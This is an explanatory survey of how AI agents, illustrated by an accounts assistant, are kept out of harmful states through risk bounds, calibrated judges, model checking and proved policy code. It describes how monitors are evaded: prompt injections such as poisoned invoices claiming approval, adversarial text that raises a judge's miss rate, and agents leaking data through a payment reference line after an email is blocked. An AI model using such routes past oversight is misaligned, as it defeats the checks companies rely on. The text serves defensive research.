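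Suppose each payment without a key has a 5 percent chance of becoming a double payment, and otherwise the assistant moves on to the next invoice. Then V₁ is 0.05, V₂ is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, and V₃ is about 0.143. Payments with a key never become double payments in this example, but permitting them too doesn't lower these values, because the worst model would still pay without a key. Removing the keyless payment from D(s) lowers them all to zero.

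#### From logs to a bound

In practice, nobody knows P exactly. Baheri and Wei estimate it separately for each pair of a state and a call, which they call a row. They take the first n outcomes recorded for the row, calculate how often each occurred, and then consider all probabilities within a certain distance of these frequencies. The distance, or radius, is:

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) )

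Here m is the number of possible outcomes in the row, R is the number of rows, and δ is the accepted chance that the true probabilities are outside the radius in at least one row.

For a row with 2 possible outcomes and 1,000 samples, with 50 rows in total and a δ of 5 percent, the logarithm is ln(2 × 50 / 0.05) = ln 2,000, or about 7.60, so β = √(0.002 × 7.60), or about 0.123. The radius β limits the total change in the probabilities. If one outcome becomes more likely, the other becomes less likely by the same amount, so each can change by at most half of β. In the worst case, an outcome that never occurred in 1,000 samples therefore still counts as 6.2 percent likely. ProbGuard's formula would give a best guess of 1/1,002, or 0.1 percent.

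The recursion now takes a second maximum, over the set C(s, a) of all probabilities within the radius:

V̄ₖ(s) = max over a in D(s), and over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) · V̄ₖ₋₁(s′)

To find the worst q, the program moves as much probability as the radius allows from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones. With confidence 1 − δ, no model behind the monitor has a chance higher than V̄_T(s₀) of reaching an unsafe state within T calls. The company can replace the model without recalculating the bound, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same.

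If the logs contain fewer than n outcomes for a row, the method allows any probabilities for that row's possible outcomes. If one of those outcomes is unsafe, the method assumes it will happen. It therefore treats a call that nobody has tried in a given state as dangerous unless the specifier can rule out harm. The logs have to cover normal work, but they needn't contain any accidents.

The specifier must choose the sample size n before looking at the logs, because the number of logged outcomes can depend on the outcomes themselves. For example, an agent might stop using a tool after its first failure. Using exactly the first n outcomes avoids this bias but discards the later ones.

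The formula gives weak bounds for payments without an idempotency key. After 1,000 recorded payments with no double payment, it bounds the probability of a double payment at 6.2 percent for the next payment and the probability of at least one double payment among the next ten at 47 percent. Lowering the bound for ten payments to 5 percent would take about 145,000 recorded payments with no double payment. The bounds are weak largely because the inequality behind the formula isn't designed for rare events. With independent samples and the same allowance for 50 rows, an exact calculation from 1,000 payments with no double payment gives 0.7 percent for one payment and about 7 percent for ten. An idempotency key is still much better, because it removes the double payment from the list of possible outcomes.

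A monitor that permits only *halt* has a bound of zero, so some monitor always meets the company's limit. To find a more useful one, Baheri and Wei start by permitting everything and remove calls one at a time until the bound is within the limit. They prefer to remove calls that add a lot of risk and that normal work rarely uses.

#### Results in a sandbox

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. The method gave an upper bound of 7.2 percent on the worst-case risk, and the true figure was 0.9 percent. They then repeated the procedure with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the bound. The method was cautious, since the monitor forbade about half of the available moves.

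The next test used a simulated file system. The agent had to make a change in a protected directory after getting confirmation. It could cause harm by giving itself write access there before confirmation and then changing or deleting files, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either.

A monitor that treated the observed frequencies as exact gave unseen outcomes a probability of zero. It certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversary then caused harm in every run. Baheri and Wei's monitor also certified zero risk, but it forbade about 4 of the 96 combinations of state and call, and the adversary could not cause harm. A simpler monitor that forbade every combination seen fewer than ten times was just as safe but blocked 80 percent of the combinations.

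Seven controllers then ran with this monitor, which was not adjusted for any of them. One was the scripted agent, and the others were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which contained a prompt injection. None of the 1,050 episodes ended in an unsafe state. With 95 percent confidence, this puts each controller's unsafe rate below 2 percent and the average across all seven below 0.29 percent.

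Without the monitor, the 7B model at the lower randomness setting was unsafe in 20.7 percent of episodes. All of these were attacked episodes, and the attack succeeded in 31 of the 39 episodes where it was tried. With the monitor, the model still proposed the injected deletion in all 39, and the monitor blocked it each time. The model completed 55.3 percent of its tasks with or without the monitor.

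This is good evidence that one monitor can work for several models, but the models were small and the researchers built the environment themselves. The monitor also blocked every harmful route, so the sandbox didn't test whether a bound of, say, 3 percent holds in a realistic setting.

#### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the chosen facts and the call, not on anything else in the conversation. The thief in the bookkeeper's mailbox breaks this assumption, because the same email sent from the same recorded state can have a different result. ProbGuard needs a similar assumption, and its statistical guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of facts either.

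Baheri and Wei test the assumption by checking whether the outcomes in a row also depend on the state before the current one. In the sandbox, they found no such dependence in the 15 rows with enough data. When they removed the fact that records confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of 7 rows. But it can't detect an influence from further back or from something the logs don't record, so logs can't prove that the facts are sufficient. Looking at more of the history also leaves fewer samples for each comparison. When they took the previous action into account as well, the test detected a problem in only 2 of the 7 rows.

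If the history changes the probabilities in any row by a distance of at most η, the bound rises by at most Tη/2, where T is the number of calls. With 10 calls and an η of 0.01, the increase is at most 5 percentage points, which equals the entire risk budget in the sandbox.

The other assumptions also cause difficulties for the accounts assistant:

- The specifier has to list every possible outcome of each call. If the list for *pay* omits a double payment, the guarantee fails.
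- Halting must always be safe. After a payment without a key it isn't, because the client library may resend the request after the agent has stopped. The specifier could treat the payment as one long call that ends only when its outcome is final.
- The response to a call must not depend on which model made it. A bank meets this condition. An email doesn't if the only recorded fact is that the assistant sent one, because one model may include a supplier's price and another may leave it out.

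For emails, the state must include a fact such as "this text contains confidential data". Labels can provide this fact, but enforcement based on them also blocks harmless messages. Any more precise answer requires a judge that reads the text.

### When a judge has to decide

Ray's theorem about which rules a gate can enforce assumes exact answers. He also studies a gate that relies on a fallible judge, usually a language model that gives each proposed call a risk score. The gate blocks any call that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks.

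Suppose a judge rates emails as low, medium or high risk, with these results:

| Score | Share of leaking emails | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| low | 5% | 70% |
| medium | 15% | 20% |
| high | 80% | 10% |

If the monitor blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 20 percent of leaks and blocks 10 percent of harmless emails. If it also blocks emails with medium scores, it misses 5 percent of leaks but blocks 30 percent of harmless emails. To catch every leak, it would have to block every email.

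Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 how to get the best possible trade-off between missed violations and false blocks. The monitor should rank its observations by how much more common each is among violations than among harmless calls, then block the calls with the highest-ranked observations first. Ray points out that no other rule using the same information can have fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. Improving on this limit requires new information, such as who wrote the instruction behind the call, rather than a cleverer way to combine the same scores.

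Even a low miss rate adds up over many calls. If each of H dangerous proposals has an independent chance β of getting through (this β is unrelated to the radius above), the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

If the judge misses 1 percent of dangerous proposals and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 dangerous proposals gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If only one in ten of the 100 proposals is dangerous on average, the chance falls to about 10 percent. To keep it below 5 percent over 100 dangerous proposals, the judge can miss no more than about one in 2,000. Misses are often not independent, though. If an attacker finds one wording that gets past the judge, the same wording may work a hundred times.

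#### Setting the threshold

Ray sets the threshold using conformal calibration, a statistical method that doesn't require knowing how the scores are distributed. The company collects n examples of real violations and has the judge score them. For an acceptable miss rate of τ, the company sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position ⌊(n + 1)τ⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

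For example, with 99 violations and a τ of 5 percent, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new violation of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps between, below and above the 99 scores. Only five of these gaps are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 5 percent. (Ties can only lower it, because the monitor also blocks scores equal to the threshold.)

With too few example violations, the position rounds down to zero and the monitor has to block everything. At a τ of 5 percent, this happens with fewer than 19 examples. To keep the risk over a whole run below δ, Ray sets τ to δ/H, where H is the number of steps in the run. For a risk of 5 percent over 100 steps, the company would need at least 1,999 examples. It can avoid dividing by H if it calibrates on whole runs instead of single calls, but then it needs labelled runs that resemble future ones.

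Ray tried this with 23 judges on the AgentDojo benchmark, counting its 97 user tasks as harmless instructions and its 35 attack goals as violations. With a target miss rate of 5 percent, all 23 judges had to block everything, because calibration used only half of the violations, which was too few. With a target of 10 percent, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions. Larger models were not always better judges.

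These figures probably understate how well the judges would perform in use, because the judges saw only the instruction, not its source. A request to transfer money can be a user's task or an attacker's goal. In another test, Ray showed three judges 123 tool calls twice, with the same instruction coming first from the user and then from a tool's output. One judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, rated the second version as riskier in 116 cases. Another, with 3 billion, did so in 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108. A monitor should therefore give the judge the source of each instruction, and the company should check that the judge uses it.

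A company that worries more about interruptions can instead calibrate on harmless examples to limit false blocks. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), this reduced false blocks by a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.0 to 0.8 percent, but the share of violations it caught fell by 6.3 percentage points. Too strict a limit can make a monitor useless by keeping it from raising any alarms. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that predict when an agent's run will fail. With false alarms limited to 10 percent, the monitor raised no alarms in 25 of 48 experimental runs.

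#### When new cases differ from the old ones

Calibration works only if future cases resemble the examples. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. After the task templates and the format of the source documents were changed, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. *ConformalGuard* recommends recalibrating after any change to the judge's model or prompt, but the company also has to notice when its invoices or suppliers change.

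Attackers deliberately change the cases a monitor judges. Ray added the same short, misleading text to what the judges read about each violation, without changing the violation itself. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, and results for the other three were inconclusive.

If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step (a different η from the one above), the guaranteed limit on the risk of a run rises from δ to δ + Hη. The company could offset this by calibrating to a stricter per-step target, δ/H − η. For a risk of 5 percent over 100 steps, this works only if η is below 0.05 percentage points. Testing known attacks can't establish that, because an untested attack may raise the miss rate more, so calibration on ordinary violations gives no guarantee against an attacker.

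### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Suppose two assistants behave identically without a monitor. When a monitor refuses an email that would leak data, one gives up and the other puts the same data in the reference line of a payment. Recordings made without a monitor can't show this difference, because no calls were refused. Ray proves the general point with a pair of two-step systems that have identical judge scores and unmonitored runs, although one needs more blocking than the other to stay safe. So no analysis of such recordings alone can always predict how a monitor will perform.

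Ray tested the monitor on 949 AgentDojo episodes with prompt injections, using an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Without a monitor, attacks succeeded in 45 episodes. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, they succeeded in 4, but the monitor blocked 78 percent of all calls and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, attacks succeeded in 30 episodes, a reduction that could be due to chance, and the monitor blocked 12 percent of calls.

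Gemma-2-9B was among the better models at judging isolated instructions, but as a monitor it did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds. In the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35 percent of calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 of 144 to 9.

Ray also repeated 389 of the episodes with and without the 3-billion-parameter judge. In 34 of them the attack succeeded only without the judge, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. Ray overstates the evidence when he takes those 5 as proof that blocking an action can steer an agent into a different attack. The number of successful attacks without the judge changed from 45 to 38 between two runs of the same 389 episodes, so some or all of the 5 could come from the same variation.

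Blocking a call can also improve what the model does next. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, the 3B model at the lower randomness setting kept trying to change its permissions before getting confirmation. After the monitor refused, the model often went back and asked for confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent. Their bound remains valid when blocking changes the model's behaviour, because it covers every sequence of permitted calls. Ray's calibration lacks this guarantee, because the proposals that follow a block may differ from the examples used to set the threshold.

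Ray shows how to calculate the best blocking strategy, accounting for how the agent reacts, for a small model of the agent and its environment with known probabilities. A company rarely knows these probabilities, so it has to test the monitor with the agent running and compare results on the same tasks with and without the monitor.

### Combining uncertain answers

A monitor may consult several judges and block an action if any of them objects. If two judges each miss 10 percent of leaks and their errors are independent, both miss the same leak 1 percent of the time. If they miss exactly the same leaks, that rate is 10 percent. The individual rates alone guarantee only that the combined miss rate is between 0 and 10 percent. If each judge also wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless emails, the two together block between 10 and 20 percent of them.

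The same problem arises when data that may be sensitive passes through several tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks how likely the data is to be sensitive as it moves from one tool to the next. The monitor calculates an upper bound on the total risk without assuming that errors are independent, because that assumption can make the risk look much lower than it is.

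The accounts assistant can reduce the risk further by asking a judge less often. The monitor can use the ledger and the idempotency key to determine whether a payment is a duplicate, without a judge. For emails, it can check the labels first and consult a judge only about texts that the company wants to release despite their labels. If the judge misses 1 percent of dangerous emails and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is about 5 percent when 5 dangerous emails reach it, compared with 63 percent when 100 do.

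## What can be proved before the agent runs?

A monitor refuses only the calls its rules forbid, and a gap in the rules can go unnoticed until the bank makes a payment twice. Model checking, a technique from the early 1980s, looks for such gaps before the agent runs. An engineer describes the possible states and steps in a small model, and a program explores every state those steps can reach. The program either reports that no forbidden state is reachable in the model or returns a counterexample, a trace that ends in a forbidden state. It doesn't need to predict which calls the language model will make, because in each state it tries every call the rules permit.

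### Searching every state of a payment

Take a single invoice, which the assistant can pay with or without an idempotency key. Four variables are enough:

- *plain* is yes once a request without a key has gone out;
- *keyed* is yes once a request with the invoice's key has gone out;
- *used* is yes once the bank has executed that key;
- *settlements* is 0, 1, or 2 or more.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 states. The assistant can send either kind of request at any time. After that, copies can reach the bank at any time and in any number, because the assistant may repeat the call, the client library may resend it or the network may deliver it twice. Every copy without a key adds a settlement. A copy with the key adds one only if *used* is no, and then sets *used* to yes.

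The search starts from the state in which nothing has happened. Each round adds the states that are one step further away.

| Round | New states without a rule | New states if every payment needs the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing sent | nothing sent |
| 1 | plain request sent; keyed request sent | keyed request sent |
| 2 | plain request paid; keyed request paid; both sent but unpaid | keyed request paid |
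| 3 | plain request paid twice (D); two others | none |

Without a rule, the search reaches D in round 3 and returns this counterexample:

1. The assistant calls *pay* without a key.
2. The bank pays.
3. A second copy of the request arrives, and the bank pays again.

No shorter trace leads to D, because the search would have found it in an earlier round. The rule "no payment without a key" removes the step that sets *plain* to yes. The search then reaches only three states, none of them in D, and stops when a round adds no new states. So no run of any length can reach D, because a longer run can only revisit those three states.

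The result depends on what the rule accepts as a key. If the monitor checks only that the key isn't empty, the assistant can make up a second one. When the model includes variables for a second key, the search finds a four-step trace in which the assistant pays with key A, the bank pays, the assistant pays with key B, and the bank pays again. The `KeyFor` rule written for FORGE blocks this trace because it accepts only the key that the company's software computed.

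An assistant that does nothing also stays out of D, so the specifier should have the program search for a trace in which the invoice gets paid. With the key rule, it finds one in two steps.

### A model of the tools and their policy

Doshi and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to their calendar agent. They modeled the agent's steps, its tools and the messages between them in Alloy, a logic-based modeling language. Each message has labels for confidentiality and integrity. The forbidden states are those in which a condition called `private_leak` is true, meaning that private data reaches a tool that is not allowed to receive it. The policy requires certain steps at certain points, such as user confirmation before data goes to an untrusted destination.

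Without the policy, the Alloy Analyzer quickly found counterexamples, such as private data in an email to an outsider, but it found none once the policy was added. It still found traces in which the agent did useful work, including one where it creates an event, moves it and emails the participants, so the policy had not stopped the agent from working.

The result assumes that the labels are correct and that each tool does only what the model describes. It also covers only traces up to a fixed length, which Doshi and colleagues don't report. In the payment example, a search limited to two steps would have missed the double payment, and a search limited to three would have missed the double payment with the made-up key. A counterexample from a bounded search is still a real trace of the model. But if the search finds nothing, the result counts as a proof for every run only once someone has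 shown that longer traces would add no new states.

### The workflow as the model

Writing a model by hand takes work, and the writer can make mistakes. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step for agents built as graphs. Each node calls a language model, runs a tool, chooses a branch or waits for a person, and the edges determine which node can come next. *Agentproof* reads the graph directly from four common agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks it without running the agent.

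One check tests whether a person approves every sensitive action. It takes the graph of the agent's possible steps, deletes every node where a person decides, and searches from the start. If the search can still reach the sensitive tool, some path avoids approval. Suppose the company's accounts assistant sends invoices above €5,000 to the treasurer and all others straight to *pay*. The check reports a violation, even though the company intended small invoices to skip the treasurer. The graph contains no amounts, so the check treats every branch as possible for every invoice.

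Every real run follows some path in the graph, so if no path breaks a rule, no run does. But the check can raise false alarms about paths that no run would take, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

Checking a rule about order requires keeping track of earlier steps, so the program turns each such rule into an automaton and searches all pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. With |V| nodes and |Q| automaton states, there are at most |V| × |Q| pairs. The largest search in the tests covered 24 pairs.

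As Xavier and colleagues define the automaton for `tool:pay -> F tool:confirm`, it reports a violation only if a second payment comes before the confirmation. A workflow that pays once and ends without confirming therefore passes, even though the rule appears to require a confirmation after every payment. Their sample policy for software deployments, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, also puts approval after the deployment, when the purpose is presumably to get approval first. The rule language has no operators for the past, so the check that deletes human nodes is the better way to require prior approval.

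#### Tests on small workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows that they wrote and seeded with defects. It found structural defects in 5, such as a step for drafting an email that was not connected to the step for sending it. It also flagged 10 for having no human approval. The researchers counted one of those 10 flags as a false alarm and report a precision of 0.75, which means that only three were clearly right and the other six were debatable.

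The graph search found a case in which the agent drafted an email and no person reviewed it. Ten random simulated runs of each workflow missed that case. The structural checks take about 105 milliseconds on a graph with 5,000 nodes.

These results depend on the program reading the graph correctly. In LangGraph, it identifies a human step by the word "human" in the step's name. It would treat a node called "treasurer_approval" as a language model and raise a false alarm. It would also treat a language-model step called "humanize_reply" as a human step, which could hide a missing approval. The program read every node and edge correctly in 27 tests, but those used simplified stand-ins for real workflows. Some frameworks also let an agent change its graph while it runs, and the company then has to repeat the check.

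The method can prove less about the accounts assistant as described so far, in which one language model can call any tool at any time. The assistant's graph has edges from the language model to every tool and back, so every order of calls is possible. A formal model of the assistant can support proofs about order only if it includes the monitor, as the payment model included the key rule.

*AgentVerify* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, describes a similar design. The language model makes arbitrary choices inside a machine with about 120 states, and 23 templates help the specifier write rules for it. The evaluation checked recorded runs of 15 synthetic scenarios instead of searching that machine. Its accuracy was 86.67 percent, compared with 80 percent for simple conditions checked before and after each action. The difference is one scenario and could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The preprint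 also reports splitting the 15 scenarios equally between two levels of difficulty, which is impossible. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

### Proofs about the policy's own code

A model check can show that a rule is strong enough, but the monitor may still contain a bug and enforce a different rule. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, therefore prove statements about the monitor's code. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with a contract for it in the form {A} p {B}. This means that if A is true before program p runs, B is true afterwards. A contract for the key rule could be:

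{ k₀ is the key computed for invoice i }

allowed = policy(i, k, k₀)

{ if allowed is true, then k = k₀ }

A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets its contract for all inputs. It reasons about the code instead of testing values one at a time, so it can cover infinitely many possible keys. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and revises the function, up to a fixed number of attempts.

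The proof covers only the step from the function's arguments to its verdict. A language model also writes the contract, and Miculicich and colleagues say a user has to check it. While the agent runs, another call to a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. If one argument is "approved by the treasurer" and a poisoned invoice claims such an approval, the model might fill in "yes", and the proved function would allow the payment. For *pay*, it would be safer to have ordinary software take the arguments from the tool call and the company's records.

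VeriGuard reduced successful attacks to zero for all four models tested on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark with four kinds of attack. A much simpler guard, a language model that judged directly whether each action followed the policy, did the same. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate fell from 53.5 percent to zero before they added the proof. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the proof adds any protection.

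VeriGuard with GPT-4o gave the right verdict 95.1 percent of the time on Mind2Web-SC, a benchmark of web tasks that certain users aren't allowed to perform. It caught 99 percent of forbidden actions. A function can't break a contract that Nagini has proved it meets, so the errors must come from wrong contracts, wrong arguments or functions that were still unproved when the attempts ran out.

#### Cheaper checks without a prover

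The NOMOS compiler turns a written policy into rules and checks them without a prover. Yu and colleagues prepared two tables for it, one listing the tools that can make each condition true and the other listing the arguments each condition reads. The compiler compares the tool and argument names in these tables with the company's tools, which takes milliseconds.

If a rule blocks tools that can satisfy its own condition, the compiler removes those tools from the rule. This is how it repaired the shop's rule that blocked the tools for identifying customers. The compiler also rejects rules whose condition no available tool can satisfy. It repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 rules proposed for the airline and 7 of the 53 proposed for the shop because of structural defects.

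Another check improved security. A rule for AgentDojo's Slack tasks was supposed to block messages to unknown recipients, but it never applied because it relied on an argument called `recipient`, which the tool didn't have. The compiler replaced the condition with a broader one that uses the tool's actual arguments. Attacks that the agent carried out fell from 15 of 105 cases to none. But the broader condition also blocked so much legitimate work that completion of harmless tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

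The compiler checks each rule separately for known defects, so it can miss conflicts between rules. For example, one rule might block *check payment status* until the assistant has looked up the supplier, while another blocks *look up supplier* until it has checked the status. Each rule passes, but together they make both tools unusable. A search for forbidden states would miss this conflict. A model checker would reveal it if asked to find a trace in which the assistant looks up a supplier, because no such trace exists.

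### When the model differs from the real tools

The earlier proof holds for the payment model but not for the bank, because the model left out that keys expire. Expiry can be added as a step that sets *used* back to no. The search then finds a way into D even with the key rule: the assistant sends a payment request with the key, the bank pays, the key expires, and a late copy of the request makes the bank pay again.

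The company can close this gap by also refusing any payment that the ledger shows as already made. The new proof must also assume that no copy of a request stays in transit longer than the key lasts, and that the ledger is up to date when the key expires. Model checking can't establish either assumption, but someone has to write both down to do it, and the company can then ask the bank whether they hold.

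The model may also lack a relevant event. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must answer every email from a certain sender. An agent can read the email, leak a password and then answer, and still satisfy the rule, because the model has no event for leaking a password.

Even a model with the right events can allow more than one way to record a run. In another of their examples, a rule forbids acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between. An agent acquires the resource and hands it to a sub-agent. The run follows the rule if the log records the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but breaks it if the log records that release after the sub-agent finishes. The specifier therefore has to define how real events become events in the model.

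Barke and Murali also point out that an agent may rewrite its own memory, plans or instructions after the check. A proof that already covers every permitted call the language model could make still holds after such a rewrite. A new tool, a new permission or a change to the monitor invalidates the proof, because each can add steps that the search didn't cover.

### Too many states

Each invoice in the payment model has 24 states, so ten invoices have 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion. This growth is the main practical obstacle to model checking. A specifier can often avoid it by finding parts of the model that don't affect each other and checking them separately. A payment on one invoice can't put another invoice into D, so checking a single invoice is enough. This doesn't work for C, the set of states in which the company can't pay its wages, because all payments come out of one bank balance.

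A complete search may be impossible, even in principle, for a system with infinitely many states. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved this for computer permissions in 1976. They described permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands can change the table if certain rights are present. For example, the owner of a file may give someone else the right to read it. Other commands create or delete rows and columns. The researchers asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before, which they called a leak.

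No algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands. Commands can simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, by adding a row and a column to the table whenever the machine needs more space. They can be written so that a right leaks if and only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts.

They also found restricted systems for which an algorithm exists:

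- **No command creates anything.** The table can't grow, so the number of possible tables is finite. With s rows, o columns and r rights there are 2ˢᵒʳ tables of full size, which is about a billion for 3 rows, 5 columns and 2 rights. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.
- **Each command makes only one elementary change.** This excludes many ordinary commands, such as one that creates a file and also makes its creator the owner.

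In the same year, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder described a more practical case, their take-grant model, in which rights can spread only through a few fixed operations. An algorithm can detect possible leaks in this model in time proportional to the size of the system.

The accounts assistant's tools don't create users or permissions, so a complete search of its permissions is possible. It would no longer be possible if the assistant could start any number of sub-agents and pass permissions to them. Under a rule that Barke and Murali list, a sub-agent may start only with permissions its parent already has. If sub-agents can't gain permissions in any other way, induction shows that none of them ever has a permission the original assistant lacked. The undecidability result rules out a single method that works for all systems, but not a proof for a particular system.

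### Checking a sample of runs instead

When nobody can write a workable model, researchers can run the agent and check what it does. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for language models that control simulated household robots. They merged several runs into a tree and checked every branch against rules written in temporal logic. They state that this gives no formal guarantee, because the tree contains only the runs they sampled. They consider a complete search often infeasible in a realistic home, where the number of states grows exponentially and there is no practical way to translate what the robot sees into symbols.

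Sampling can easily miss rare events. If one payment in 1,000 goes out twice, a test of 500 payments has about a 61 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of missing the error. A model checker finds the double payment however unlikely it is, if the model contains the steps that lead to it.

But sampled runs can also reveal dangers that a model leaves out. Zhan and colleagues checked the robots' plans, which were lists of intermediate goals, and separately checked simulated runs. Claude Opus 4.7's plans followed the safety rules in 91.9 percent of 91 long tasks, but only 55.0 percent of its simulated runs on the full set of tests did. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how many violations the plan checks missed. But some violations, such as a lit candle close to paper, could be detected only in the simulation because the plans lacked the necessary physical detail.

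The company can also check its payment model by replaying each counterexample on the bank's test system. In each test run, it drops the confirmation and resends the request. If the test system pays twice, the gap is real. If it pays once, the model may include a step that the bank can't take. Before removing that step, the specifier should confirm with the bank that the live system behaves the same way.

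## Can an agent kept out of forbidden states still finish its work?

A monitor that refuses every tool call keeps the accounts assistant from leaking a record or paying twice, but it also leaves every invoice unpaid. Anyone testing a monitor therefore has to count finished tasks as well as violations. The safe success rate combines the two. For n tasks, it is

SSR = (1/n) Σ successᵢ · (1 − violationᵢ)

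Here successᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i correctly, and violationᵢ is 1 if it broke at least one rule during the task. Each is 0 otherwise.

Suppose the assistant has 100 invoices to pay, and without a monitor it pays 30 of them before getting an approval the policy requires. The company then adds a monitor that blocks those 30 payments.

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor, agent gives up after a block | Monitor, agent recovers from 20 blocks |
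|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, no violation | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Paid, with a violation | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Not paid | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Safe success rate | 50% | 50% | 70% |

In the middle column, violations fall from 30 to zero, but the safe success rate stays the same because every unsafe success has become a failure. The rate rises only if the assistant asks for the missing approval and then pays. It can fall if the monitor blocks some of the 50 payments that were fine.

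### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents kept out of forbidden states could still finish their work on the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. Sah and colleagues ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, through 2,970 conversations.

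Their strictest design used the same model in three roles. One copy planned, another proposed the next action, and a third checked the proposal against the company's rules. If the checker refused a proposal, it gave a reason and the agent could revise. After three refusals in a row, the last proposal went through anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5 percent of monitored runs. Afterwards, a script checked for three kinds of violation: changing a record before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's consent, and using made-up identifiers.

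| Model and domain | Completed, no monitor | Completed, monitor | Completed safely, no monitor | Completed safely, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The monitored agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax.

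Dantas and colleagues use the term for something else. In their summary, the monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because the agents found other unsafe routes. They also list "enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate) among the field's main claims. The table doesn't support that claim, because the rate was close to zero without the monitor and stayed the same or rose slightly with it.

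The 94 percent is the share of non-compliant proposals that the checker caught for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the shop. The audit still found a made-up identifier in 93.7 percent of that model's shop conversations. The checker and the audit must have been counting different things. If the checker had caught 94 percent of the violations that the audit counted, there would have been about 16 refusals for each violation that got through. But across all the monitored runs, there was little more than one series of refusals per conversation, and nearly every series was a single refusal.

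This may be because the checker was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer, since the agent needs such a search to establish who the customer is. In one conversation, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postal code 12345. The search returned an account, and the agent completed the task. The audit counts this search as a violation, but the checker was instructed to allow such searches, so the audit and the checker in effect used different forbidden sets. This conversation had no monitor, so the agent did not invent the name to get around a block.

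#### What happens after a block

Sah and colleagues report that agents rarely recovered from an intervention. In about 85 percent of cases, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and either looped or stalled. In 28 conversations, the checker refused three times in a row, giving the same reason each time, and only one of these conversations ended in success.

However, these agents usually failed even in conversations with no refusal and no tool error, completing 21.3 percent of them. They completed 18.7 percent of conversations with only a refusal, 13.1 percent with only a tool error, and 7.7 percent with both. Harder tasks probably cause more refusals and more errors, so even these differences may overstate the effect of a block.

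Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that because a model sees few refusals in training, a block puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to err, and that each error makes the situation less familiar still. According to a known result on imitation learning, mistakes can then grow with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. No study in their survey tests this hypothesis.

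They rate the certainty of the evidence for the verifier tax as "Very Low", the lowest of four levels, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They chose this rating because the evidence comes from one study of one narrow kind of task, and the main figures lack confidence intervals.

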